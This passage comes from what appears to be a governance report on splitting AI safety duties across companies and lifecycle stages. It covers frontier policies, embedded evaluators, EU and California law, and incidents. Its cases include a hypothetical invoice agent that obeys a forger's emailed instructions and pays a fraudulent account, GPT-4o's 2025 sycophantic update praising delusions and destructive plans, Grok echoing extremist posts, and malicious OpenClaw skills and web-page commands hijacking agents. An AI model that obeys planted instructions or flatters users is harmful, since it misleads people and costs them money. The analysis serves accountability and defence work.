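Some of the policies have changed since the researchers scored them. Anthropic was scored on its May 2025 framework and issued a new version in February 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May, covers models it has deployed externally and, in some cases, internal use that could let a model get around oversight. In August the company said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The two leaders' scores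 are therefore out of date, but the newer policies would not necessarily score higher. Stelling and colleagues found that some earlier revisions had weakened commitments without clear justification.

### Who can enforce a gate against its own company

Someone outside the project team has to have the power to refuse a release. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but company leaders can reject them. The group therefore needs the leaders' support to stop a project team from releasing a model, and it can't stop a release the leaders want.

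A board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware require its directors to consider only the company's mission when they decide on safety and security. This gives the directors grounds to refuse a profitable release. But they depend on others for test results, and managers who want the release may not be the most reliable source.

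Anyone at OpenAI can propose an incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements about whether to publish it. Governments can add penalties where the law allows it. Both companies have also begun to let outsiders monitor them from the inside.

### Outside assessors with inside access

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

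| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed for each assessor |
| Publication | METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them | Assessors publish independently |
| What the company can hold back | Narrow redactions | Redactions of confidential information, and it can request delays |

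Anthropic's terms give METR broader access and firmer rights to publish. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings, and its other evaluators have less access and weaker publication rights. OpenAI's arrangement brings in more organisations, so one assessor may notice what another misses. Its protocols also cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

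A more basic objection is that an assessor can't enforce anything. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, has close social ties to the company and holds no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Anthropic published its terms a month later, and its promise not to veto METR's reports answers part of the criticism, but not the point about revocation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded assessors to bank supervisors, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

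Assessors can still make a gate harder to ignore. If METR reports that a company has waived its own threshold, directors, customers and regulators can respond. Their response will be too late if the report appears after the release, or after a model in training has reached someone else's systems. A company could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance that an assessor's written objection delays the next stage until the board replies.

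## Who must act when several companies build one system

Anthropic and OpenAI can run release gates because each trains and tests its own models and decides who may use them. No single company has that much control over the invoice agent, because five companies control parts of it, and those parts are rarely at the same lifecycle stage.

### One morning, three stages

Suppose the wholesaler's managers meet one morning to discuss whether an agent could pay their suppliers.

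| Company | What it is doing that morning | Stage of its own part |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Serving the model to thousands of customers | Runtime |
| Cloud platform | Running other companies' software | Runtime |
| Connector provider | Passing on payments for other businesses | Runtime |
| Agent developer | Testing the invoice product with a fake bank | Development |
| Wholesaler | Deciding which payments an agent could make | Design |

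An agent developer builds on a model that is already at runtime, so a single moment can belong to two or more lifecycle stages. A rule like "complete red teaming before runtime" then has no single deadline, because the deadline has passed for the model but not for the agent.

The mismatch matters most when one company changes its part. If the model developer moves its customers to a new version in June, it has probably tested that version for weeks. The wholesaler has changed nothing, but its live payment agent may now behave differently. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) points out that customers may not see such updates or may lack the capacity to reassess the system afterwards.

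Deployment can also affect development, because some AI providers test and refine their models on customers' inputs. Invoices that the agent reads at runtime could then become development data for the next model.

### Duties for each party

Some frameworks avoid this ambiguity by assigning work to parties as well as stages. The report of the 2026 Singapore meeting (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) lists duties for different parties under each of its ten principles. The table summarizes four of these lists.

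| Function | Model developer | Agent developer | Deployer | Cloud platform | Shared or conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | None listed | Limit permissions to the current task; check tool access before each action | Require new approval for actions outside the task; restrict access to the host computer | Provide isolated environments with limited file and network access | Whoever controls the product enforces isolation |
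| Adversarial testing | Attack the model before release | Red-team the agent, and continue as its abilities change | Test its own tool connections and settings, including with simulated compromised tools | Offer testing tools such as vulnerability scanners | Exchange information about threats |
| Runtime assurance | None listed | Check information before the agent stores it; make memory reversible | Separate sessions; set thresholds for stepping in; manage stored memory | Isolate each session and clear it afterwards | Monitor the agent without relying on its own reports |
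| Interruption | None listed | Build ways to stop and redirect the agent outside its reasoning | Decide when to intervene | None listed | Whoever controls the execution environment reverses the agent's effects |

The model developer has a duty of its own in only one row, partly because the report leaves out risks that an agent inherits from its model, unless acting as an agent makes them worse. Elsewhere, the report calls for model developers to announce material changes to a model so that others can recheck whether the agent's credentials are valid. The wholesaler could also use these announcements to decide when to repeat its tests.

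Several duties go to whoever has control, which is sensible because who has control varies between products. If the model developer also sells the finished agent, it should enforce the agent's isolation. If a deployer installs open-source software on its own machines, much of that work falls to the deployer. Huawei Cloud, for example, warns users of the open-source agent OpenClaw that an attacker who compromises the agent could take over the whole computer.

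Conditional duties can still leave gaps. The developer, the platform or an independent organisation may do the continuous monitoring, so each could assume another is doing it. The duty to reverse an agent's effects can also fall on a company that can't perform it. A cloud platform may be able to restore a deleted file from a backup, but it can't recall a payment from a stranger's bank account.

The table also has no column for the connector provider, even though its software is the last that can stop a payment. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that current practice only partly addresses risky connectors and configuration errors. Their lists are non-binding guidance, so the wholesaler would need to write them into its contracts.

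### Upstream and downstream safety

The companies may also mean different things when they say that a system is safe. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes two traditions of safety work. Upstream safety examines a general model, for example to see whether it could help someone build a weapon. Downstream safety examines a particular use, as engineers have long done for aircraft and medical devices. The table summarises the paper's comparison of the two.

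| | Upstream safety | Downstream safety |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | What is the model capable of? | How could this system cause harm here? |
| Finding risks | Capability tests and red teaming | Tracing hazards to their causes and effects |
| Controls | Further training, input filters, monitoring | Backup components, varied designs, highly reliable parts |
| What it lacks | The setting, which determines how serious a failure is | Methods that can analyse a general model and keep up with its changes |

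The setting can change both the danger and the remedy. In a care home, a humanoid robot might need to limit the force it uses when touching a frail resident. In a factory, the people at risk may be maintenance workers, who most need a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

Engineers have tried to analyse components without knowing their final use, but McDermid and colleagues found this difficult. One of them advised on an electric motor that a carmaker might fit to each wheel, to the rear axle or in some other arrangement. Covering every possible arrangement was harder than analysing one actual car. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

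The two traditions also expect very different failure rates. Downstream engineers may aim for fewer than one unsafe failure per million operations or hours, while attacks on language models can succeed in tens of percent of attempts. These figures are not directly comparable, because whether a successful attack harms anyone depends on how the model is used, which the attack success rate does not measure.

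McDermid and colleagues suggest connecting the traditions by turning upstream findings into prompts for downstream analysis. Engineers already use standard words to imagine how a process could go wrong. For the invoice agent, four of these words might lead to the following hazards:

- **Omission:** the agent never pays a genuine invoice.
- **Commission:** it pays for something nobody ordered.
- **Too much:** it pays 4,000 euros instead of 400.
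- **Other than:** it pays the right amount to the wrong account.

The model developer might know that its model does worse on documents unlike its training data. The agent developer could then ask how this weakness might produce each hazard. For example, "1,250" on a German invoice can mean one and a quarter euros, but a model trained mostly on English number formats might read it as more than a thousand. Either company might miss this problem on its own, since the model developer doesn't know about the German supplier and the agent developer may not know about the weakness.

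McDermid and colleagues haven't tested their proposal, and they think people could not do this work by hand as fast as models change. The company frameworks they examined date from 2024 or earlier, and some have since added reviews of how staff use a model. Their main point still holds for the wholesaler, which can infer little about the chance of a wrong payment from a good score for the model until someone has analysed how the agent uses it.

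### Whether a model can be safe by itself

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology. They argue that, with a few exceptions, safety questions can't be answered until someone specifies the setting. Their main example is a phishing email, which tricks people into opening a harmful link. The email may look like any message about an urgent deadline. The harm is in the linked page, which the model is not shown when it writes the email. A model that refused all such requests would also have to refuse to write ordinary emails.

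They conclude that most defences against misuse, such as software that scans incoming email, should be outside the model. They suspect that people still believe safety is a property of the model because the belief is convenient. If it were true, a developer would be liable when its safety guarantee failed, and nobody would need to work out the other companies' roles.

In the short reply *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or its setting. Deciding where a safeguard belongs takes care, and a blanket rule either way doesn't help.

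The disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor say that aligning models is useful, that some content is harmful in any setting, and that their argument is weaker for accidents and planted instructions. The invoice agent needs safeguards both in the model and in the product built on it. An email alone doesn't show whether an account number belongs to the packaging supplier, so that check has to use the wholesaler's records. But the tendency to obey instructions inside documents comes from the model, so the model developer can reduce it once for every product built on that model.

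### Responsibility along a supply chain

If safety depends on several companies, someone has to decide which of them answers for a failure. Cobbe and colleagues argue that this is difficult because a company usually knows its direct suppliers and customers, and perhaps theirs, but little about the rest of the chain. They call the limit of this knowledge the "accountability horizon".

Assessing a model's risks requires knowing both how it was built and how people will use it. The developer doesn't know enough about its use, the wholesaler doesn't know enough about how it was built, and often no company knows enough about both, so risk assessment suffers. Piorkowski and colleagues similarly note that buyers often don't receive details of how the developer built the model and tested it for risk.

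Each organisation in a chain can add its own system prompt but, according to *Position is Power* (2025), can see only the prompts it contributed. The model developer might tell the model to be as helpful as possible, and the agent developer might tell it to avoid unnecessary questions. Together, these instructions could discourage the agent from asking about a suspicious invoice, although each seems harmless to the company that wrote it.

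Unequal bargaining power makes this worse, because a customer may depend on a large AI provider for its whole product while the provider depends little on any one customer. Cobbe and colleagues describe providers that use standard contracts to keep control of their services while disclaiming responsibility for what customers do with them.

One reply is that a single organisation can be held responsible even when several contributed to the problem. Regulators often take this approach and let that organisation deal with its suppliers. The Dutch tax authority, for example, used an automated system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. It argued that no person had decided to discriminate. The country's data protection authority rejected this argument because an organisation that uses such a system is responsible for its results.

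*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show that autonomy is a poor excuse under data protection law. The paper argues that the organisation using the AI should remain primarily responsible but can't manage every risk alone. Suppliers may keep a risk confidential or be unaware of it. Some risks may arise only when several suppliers' products interact, even if each supplier made a reasonable choice.

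In theory, the wholesaler could demand the missing information by contract. Reed and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because suppliers protect trade secrets and a customer may not know what to ask for. They suggest that regulators publish guidance on what customers should obtain. This would help a small wholesaler know what to request, though a large supplier could still refuse to provide it.

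Making one company answer for everything can also discourage it from looking for problems. If the wholesaler monitors its agent closely, the records may show that it knew about a fault and continued, whereas if it does little monitoring, it can claim that it didn't know. A regulator could counter this by being more lenient with companies that monitor well, or by penalising those that fail to monitor.

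Another reply is that it is unclear how common these long, opaque chains are. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds that researchers have documented relatively little about the relationships between the companies involved. Cobbe and colleagues explain convincingly how accountability could become scattered among companies, but they don't measure how often this happens. They also accept that some companies supply only supporting services and that those responsible don't all bear equal responsibility. Each duty should therefore go to the company that can perform it.

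### How EU law divides the duties

The EU AI Act assigns duties according to a company's role. A "provider" develops a model or system and puts it on the market under its own name, and a "deployer" uses a system in its work. The table lists the main duties and when they apply.

| Role in the Act | Company in the invoice example | Main duties | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Model developer | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, publish a summary of its training content | August 2025 |
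| Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Model developer, if its model is among the most capable | Also evaluate and reduce large-scale risks, and report serious incidents | August 2025 |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Agent developer, if its product were high-risk | Manage risks, test and document the system, monitor it after sale | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Wholesaler, if the product were high-risk | Follow the instructions, provide competent oversight, check input data, monitor, keep logs, suspend use if a risk appears | December 2027 or August 2028 |

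The dates in the last two rows come from the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), it delayed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers uses that the Act lists, such as education and recruitment, and the later one covers AI in products that already have EU safety rules. So in December 2026, the duties on general-purpose models apply, but the main duties on high-risk systems do not. Two new prohibitions also began on 2 December, according to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (Abreu Advogados, 2026).

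The delay makes little difference to the invoice agent, because paying suppliers is not one of the listed high-risk uses. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. An agent could therefore move large sums without the Act's main duties applying to its developer or deployer, even after 2027. Other laws, such as contract and data protection law, still apply.

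### When a company's role changes

A company can take on a new role without intending to. Under Article 25, a deployer or another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system in three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of another AI system so that the system becomes high-risk.

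If the wholesaler connected the invoice agent to its recruitment mailbox and had it reject job applicants, the third rule would apply. The wholesaler would then need to test and document a product it didn't build and can't inspect.

Cobbe and colleagues criticised this result in the draft Act, under which a customer could have had duties over training and testing while the original developer had none. The final Act addresses part of the criticism by requiring model developers to give information to companies that build on their models. Article 25 also requires the earlier provider of a system to cooperate with the new one, and it calls for a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) describes this agreement as the means of passing on documentation. Such an agreement could cover the connector provider, even though it has no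 row in the table.

The information may still not fit its purpose. A model developer can describe known biases in its training data, but Reed and colleagues note that the developer probably can't predict how the risks would differ between a bank in Frankfurt and one in London.

Separate rules apply to changing a general-purpose model. Guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025 treat a company as the provider of a modified model if its changes use more than a third of the computing power of the original training:

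**Threshold = computing power of the original training ÷ 3**

A common estimate of training computation is 6 × the number of weights × the number of tokens. A model with 100 billion weights, trained on 50 trillion tokens, would take about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, so the threshold would be a third of that, or 10²⁵. If the agent developer fine-tunes this model once on 50,000 invoices of 1,000 tokens each, the fine-tuning takes about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 1/330,000 of the threshold.

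The threshold spares small companies from duties meant for model developers, but it is a poor measure of danger, because fine-tuning far below it can still weaken a model's safeguards.

Agents may also change without anyone modifying them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, 2026) identifies the boundary between expected adaptation and "substantial modification" as particularly difficult for agents. If an agent's stored notes gradually change how it handles invoices, it is unclear whether this ever becomes a modification, or whose it would be.

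### Monitoring after the sale

Providers of high-risk systems will also have to monitor those systems after selling them. This duty spans lifecycle stages and companies. The provider has to learn from how the system behaves at runtime, but the deployer sees the results and the cloud platform may store the logs. If the agent developer can't read the wholesaler's payment records, it may never find out that the agent paid a forger.

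A contract can fix this by requiring the wholesaler to report wrong payments and giving the developer access to selected logs. Access should be limited because payment records reveal prices and suppliers. The agent developer would benefit from such a contract today, even though the Act doesn't require the developer to monitor an invoice agent.

### California's narrower law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. As passed, the law requires them to publish a report when they release a new frontier model and to tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework.

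The California law avoids much of the supply-chain problem by regulating only the start of the chain, where the company that has to describe its tests also runs them. But the law focuses on catastrophes, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over a billion dollars of damage. It imposes no duties on a company that merely builds an agent on someone else's model, or on a wholesaler that uses that agent. The EU Act covers more of the chain, but many of those duties do not apply yet.

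### One wrong payment, five companies

Suppose a later version of the invoice product can also correct errors in supplier records, such as an old address. Its developer offers only two permission levels, "read invoices" and "full access", and the wholesaler chooses full access.

1. A forger writes to the agent in the packaging supplier's name. The email contains an invoice for 4,800 euros, the amount of a real order, and says that the supplier has changed banks.
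2. The agent replaces the account number in the supplier's record.
3. The agent requests the payment. The amount is below the 5,000-euro limit, the supplier is on file and the account matches the record, so the connector sends the money.
4. Three weeks later, the real supplier asks why nobody has paid.

Every check worked as its designers intended. The table shows each company's position, assuming that the contracts contain only basic terms.

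| Company | What it knew | What it could block | What it had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model sometimes acts on false instructions in documents | The model's output, but it couldn't tell that the account was false | Under EU law, give the agent developer information about the model |
| Agent developer | The product could change bank details and then pay | The change, by keeping bank details out of the agent's reach | Under its contract, supply a working product; under the Singapore guidance, limit permissions to the task |
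| Cloud platform | The agent was running normally | The whole agent or its network connection, but not one suspicious payment | Under its contract, isolate the agent and store its logs |
| Connector provider | The account number had changed minutes before the payment | The change and the payment | Under its contract, apply the agreed payment rules |
| Wholesaler | How to reach the real supplier | Full access, before launch; the payment, if someone had alerted the staff | Pay the real supplier and control its own spending |

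The wholesaler is the clearest case of a company that has a duty without adequate means to meet it. It still owes the supplier 4,800 euros, but nobody told its staff about the new account, and the product offered no way to permit address corrections alone. Under the Singapore guidance, the wholesaler should also test its tool connections by simulating an attack, but a small finance team is unlikely to have the skills for this, and the software belongs to other companies. The wholesaler bears some blame because it could have required staff to phone suppliers about new bank details. It could also have refused full access, but that would have meant giving up the agent's payments altogether.

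The connector provider, by contrast, had the information and the power to stop the fraud, because both the change and the payment passed through its software. But its contract required it to run only the agreed checks, and the payment passed them all.

Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholars Fraser and Suzor, who argue that a responsible party needs knowledge and control at the same time. The companies could meet that standard in two ways. They could give the wholesaler the means to perform its duty, with a separate permission for bank details and an alert whenever they change. Or they could assign the connector provider a task it can already carry out, such as holding payments to a changed account until an employee has phoned the supplier. The hold would slightly delay payment to suppliers that really had changed banks.

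The agent developer is in the best position to arrange both. It designs the permissions and can choose a connector that offers the hold, whereas the wholesaler may have no direct contract with the connector provider. The developer also sells to many wholesalers, so one change could protect them all. But it doesn't bear the 4,800-euro loss, so it may do nothing until a customer insists or a contract makes it share the cost.

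## How the division between stages holds up in deployed systems

The wholesaler fraud is an invented example, so it can't show how often the division of safety work between stages fails in practice. Evidence from real systems is limited, and much of it comes from the companies involved. This evidence covers four problems: safety information that never reaches the next company, faults that pass testing, changes made after approval, and add-ons written by unknown developers.

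Any of these could mean that a company did its assigned work badly, or that the division gave the work to nobody or to someone who couldn't do it. More care helps if a company neglected its own task, but not if no company had the task.

### Safety information that stops at the handoff

A deployer needs to know how the agent developer tested an agent, and the agent developer needs to know how the model developer tested the model. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) searched for this kind of information about 30 widely used agents: 12 chat products, such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code, 5 agents that operate a web browser or a device, and 13 business platforms where customers set up their own agents.

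Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, or 1,350 in all, from public documents and demos. Each researcher handled the topics they knew best, and a colleague reviewed every entry. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries but received substantive comments on only 4 of the 30 agents.

The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries (56%) in the eight fields on safety, evaluation and social impact. The table gives some details. A system card is a developer's published account of how it tested a system.

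| Finding | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Has a system card for the agent itself, not just for its model | 4 |
| No published results from the developer's own safety tests | 25 |
| No information about tests by outsiders | 23 |
| No documented guardrails | 9 |
| Runs autonomously with no documented way to stop it | 4 |

The four agents in this sample with their own system cards are ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, although one of the paper's case studies counts only two. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build these agents on models they trained themselves. These companies are also large and closely watched, so training their own models may not be the only reason they published system cards.

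Nearly all of the 30 agents use a GPT, Claude or Gemini model, so most of the other developers depend on the same three companies. A safety fault in one model could appear in many products at once. This concentration also helps evaluators, who can focus on a handful of models, but their results would leave out the tools and permissions that each agent developer adds.

With HubSpot's Breeze Agents, for example, businesses create agents by filling in templates, and the agents run on OpenAI's models. HubSpot can't foresee everything its customers will build, and the customers can't inspect the model. HubSpot had a security company try to break into the product, but Staufer and colleagues found no public description of the methods or results.

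A blank entry means only that the researchers found nothing public, and the index describes the agents as they were on 31 December 2025. HubSpot may show its test results to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement, in which case the handoff works but outsiders can't see it. Still, private disclosure probably helps a large bank more than a small wholesaler.

If a developer withholds its test results, the problem is how the division between stages was carried out, and publishing the results would fix much of it. But a platform such as HubSpot can't test a workflow that its customer hasn't invented yet. Even if HubSpot published everything, testing only before the sale would miss these workflows, so somebody has to test each agent again after the customer builds it.

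### Systems that passed their tests and then failed

In June 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat surveyed companies about how they test agents. Half said that in the previous 12 months they had deployed an agent or language-model feature that passed their internal evaluations but then caused a customer-facing failure, and a quarter said this had happened more than once (*The agent evaluation gap*).

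The June sample had 157 respondents from organisations with at least 100 employees. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports the August results, from 140 respondents. *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows* (Kota, 2026) gives some figures from October.

| Survey | Companies that test before release and saw a tested system fail a customer |
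|---|---|
| June | About 54% (50% of all respondents, 8% of whom did no testing) |
| August | 61% |
| October | About 21% (42% saw a failure get past testing, and about half of those failures reached customers) |

These figures can't all be good estimates of the same thing. If each survey covered the previous 12 months, the August and October periods would overlap by about ten months, so a real fall from 61% to 21% is very unlikely. The difference probably comes from who answered or how VentureBeat worded the question. Respondents chose to take part, and the June and August reports warn against treating them as representative. Kota summarises the series as "roughly 42% to 52%", which doesn't fit the August result.

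The question is also very broad, because a failure could be an incorrect output, a broken workflow or a "quality incident". A chatbot that gave the wrong delivery date would count as much as one that leaked medical records, and a company with one failure in 200 releases would count as much as one whose only release failed. There is also no comparison with ordinary software, which can fail after passing tests too.

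The surveys therefore support only the claim that such failures are not rare. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a similarly large figure from a survey by the research firm EMA. But that figure does not measure how often agents fail after passing a test, because an agent can exceed its intended scope without having passed any test for it.

The June answers about monitoring may be more useful. About half of the organisations (51%) monitored only whether their agents were functioning, such as whether they responded quickly and without errors. Only 23% had monitoring built to check whether the answers were right. If the invoice agent sent money to the wrong account in half a second, with no error message, the more common kind of monitoring would not detect a problem. This is a fault in execution, since testing always leaves some risk for runtime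 monitoring to find and many companies are not checking for it. As a result, the surveys may also miss failures that the companies never noticed.

Some companies seem to have become more cautious. In July, 20% of respondents whose organisations used autonomous agents expected to keep human approval of the agents' changes to live systems for the foreseeable future. In August, 42% did. Plumb notes that the two samples contained different people and that the data don't establish a cause.

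In October, the 24% of respondents that let agents make such changes without human review reported far more failures that testing had missed than the others did. Human reviewers may have caught faults at the other companies, or the companies without reviewers may release more changes and so have more opportunities to fail.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

OpenAI's account of a failed update in April 2025 explains unusually well why a particular test missed a particular fault, which a survey can't do. The update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, much more sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear.

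According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One of them added a training reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

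The company then put the combined model through its usual checks.

| Check before the full release | What it indicated |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Results were generally good |
| A trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety tests that could block a launch | Mostly about malicious users; no launch test tracked sycophancy |

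OpenAI gave good metrics more weight than a few people's unease about the update, and began releasing it on 24 April, finishing the next day. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that users soon found ChatGPT praising almost any idea, and even supporting delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI also described answers that fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

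By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The prompt change came about three days after the release began, and the rollback was complete about five days after.

OpenAI also changed how it decides whether to release a model. Before the episode, it had used tests for problems like hallucination and deception mostly to track progress, not to block launches directly. Afterwards it committed to treating such problems, and problems with reliability or personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was indirect or came from testers' impressions. It began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned an extra trial phase for volunteers.

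This was mainly a failure of execution. OpenAI's written rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, its staff had discussed the risk for some time, and some testers sensed a problem before the release. The warning came at the right stage, but OpenAI gave it too little weight when deciding whether to release.

OpenAI gives a partly different explanation, that no set of tests will catch everything and that real use reveals subtle problems like changes in tone. This is partly right, since the company did discover the extent of the problem from live use. But the small trial was also live use, and its results were misleading. It measured things like thumbs-up ratings, and the new training reward used the same kind of signal. A model that has learned to win approval will probably do well in a trial that measures approval. Having someone read a sample of the trial conversations for flattery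 would have been a more independent check.

The runtime stage worked fairly well. OpenAI watched early use over the weekend, could reduce the harm within hours, and still had an older version to return to. Harm from an agent that pays invoices would be harder to undo, because restoring an earlier model doesn't reverse payments the agent has already made.

### Changes that nobody treats as a release

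OpenAI's Sunday night repair also shows that a few lines in the system prompt can change ChatGPT's behaviour for a very large number of people without any change to the model's weights. An edit like this can just as easily cause harm.

In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. xAI apologized that month and blamed a code change upstream of the model, which it said had accidentally restored old instructions. One of these told Grok to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering, some of which were extremist. The change was active for about 16 hours, and xAI said the change was independent of the underlying language model.

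xAI's failure to test a change before making it live is a more convincing explanation of what happened that day than a fault in the division between stages. Most lifecycle frameworks would return the changed part to development, and checking an edited prompt against a set of provocative posts is ordinary development work. The division would be at fault if the company's rules required tests only for new models and treated everything after release as operation, because the company would then have had no reason to test an edit to the surrounding code.

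xAI's explanation also shouldn't clear the model completely. The company had an interest in blaming a coding mistake, which is easier to fix than a model. And even if the old instructions triggered the posts, the model still wrote them. A model trained to resist such instructions might have limited the damage, so there was probably also something to repair at an earlier stage.

### Which changes should reopen earlier findings

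Repeating every test after every edit would be safest, but a company that edits its product daily can't do two weeks of red teaming each time. A more practical rule is to repeat only the tests whose results depended on what changed. The table applies this rule to the invoice agent.

| What changes | What to check again | What should still hold |
|---|---|---|
| The model | How often it misreads amounts or obeys instructions hidden in invoices | The connector's block on large unapproved payments |
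| The system prompt | When the agent asks for help, refuses or carries on | The limits on what its credentials can do |
| A tool, such as a new web browser | The hazard analysis, isolation tests and red teaming | The bank's own limits on the agent's account |
| A permission, such as a payment limit raised to 20,000 euros | How much one mistake can cost and which payments staff see | The model's accuracy on a fixed set of invoices |
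| A source of data, such as a shared supplier folder | Who can put text in front of the agent, and what private data it could reveal | The payment limit |
| Only the outside world, such as a new invoice format | The agent's accuracy on current invoices | The limits on its permissions |

The last row is easy to overlook because none of the five companies has changed anything. Chen and colleagues include this kind of drift in their maintenance stage. A company can't rely on release notes to detect it, so some tests also need an expiry date. The right interval depends on how fast the setting changes, and a company may have to guess at first.

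A change that reduces an agent's authority needs much less scrutiny. If the wholesaler lowers the payment limit from 5,000 to 2,000 euros, it should check that staff can handle the extra approvals, but it has no reason to repeat the red teaming.

Companies need good records to know what each test result depends on. Kota recommends that each test record name the relevant versions of the model, prompt, search system and policy, the person responsible for repairs, and the changes that require a new run. One of the examples is a test for leaks of private information. Testers put a made-up secret in a private document and a harmless instruction in a public one, then ask a question likely to retrieve both. The secret must not appear in an answer, a link or a message to another tool. The company should repeat this test whenever it changes the model, the search index, the way documents enter the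 system, the access rules or the software that displays answers.

The person responsible for a test also has to hear about the change, which is difficult when another company makes it. Nine of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues studied let users choose between models from different providers. A wholesaler using such an agent could replace the tested model with an untested one, perhaps to save money. The agent developer could prevent this by offering only models it has tested, or it could run a few tests automatically after each switch and keep the payment tool off until the model passes.

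Small changes need testing too, though not always a full review. OpenAI expected its GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle, and concluded from the episode that there is no such thing as a "small" launch. The company deploying the agent could run a few minutes of automated tests after each edit and save red teaming for changes that give the agent new powers or new sources of input. But it should always test the combined version that customers will receive. OpenAI did this and still missed the update's sycophancy, because none of its launch tests covered it.

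Emergency repairs sometimes need to go live before they are tested. If OpenAI had spent a week testing its new system prompt, users would have had the worse version for another week. Staff can reasonably return to a version that has already passed, or remove a permission, without a new review. A newly written prompt is riskier because nobody has tested it with that model. Staff may still need to use one immediately, but they should then test it while it is live and replace it soon. OpenAI relied mainly on its new prompt for only a day or two before it restored the older model.

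### Add-ons written by strangers

Users can extend the open-source agent OpenClaw with "skills", which are instructions, often packaged with code, for new tasks. Anyone can write a skill. OpenClaw drew wide attention in early 2026, and Staufer and colleagues cite a February 2026 report in The Decoder that malicious skills had turned it into a malware delivery system. They also cite work by the security company Trend Micro that uses OpenClaw to illustrate hidden risks in AI assistants.

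Tests before release can't cover a skill written afterwards. OpenClaw's developers haven't seen it, its author may be the attacker, and most users who install it can't judge the code. Installing a skill feels like using the agent, but it changes the agent itself, so the product running on a user's computer may be one that no developer has tested.

Companies with closed products have a similar problem. Of the 30 agents in the index, 20 support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Staufer and colleagues conclude that every company has limited control over what happens between its agent and those tools.

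Outsiders can also manipulate an agent without it installing anything. In 2025, security researchers found several weaknesses in Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, including that it could treat malicious text on a web page as a command. ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive steps such as a purchase, but Comet worked on its own once a user had given it a task.

In OpenClaw's case, the division itself is the problem, at least if a company applies it only to the finished product. "Test in development, monitor at runtime" leaves out the moment when a user adds third-party components. Better tests of the version of OpenClaw that its developers publish would not have found a malicious skill that did not exist yet.

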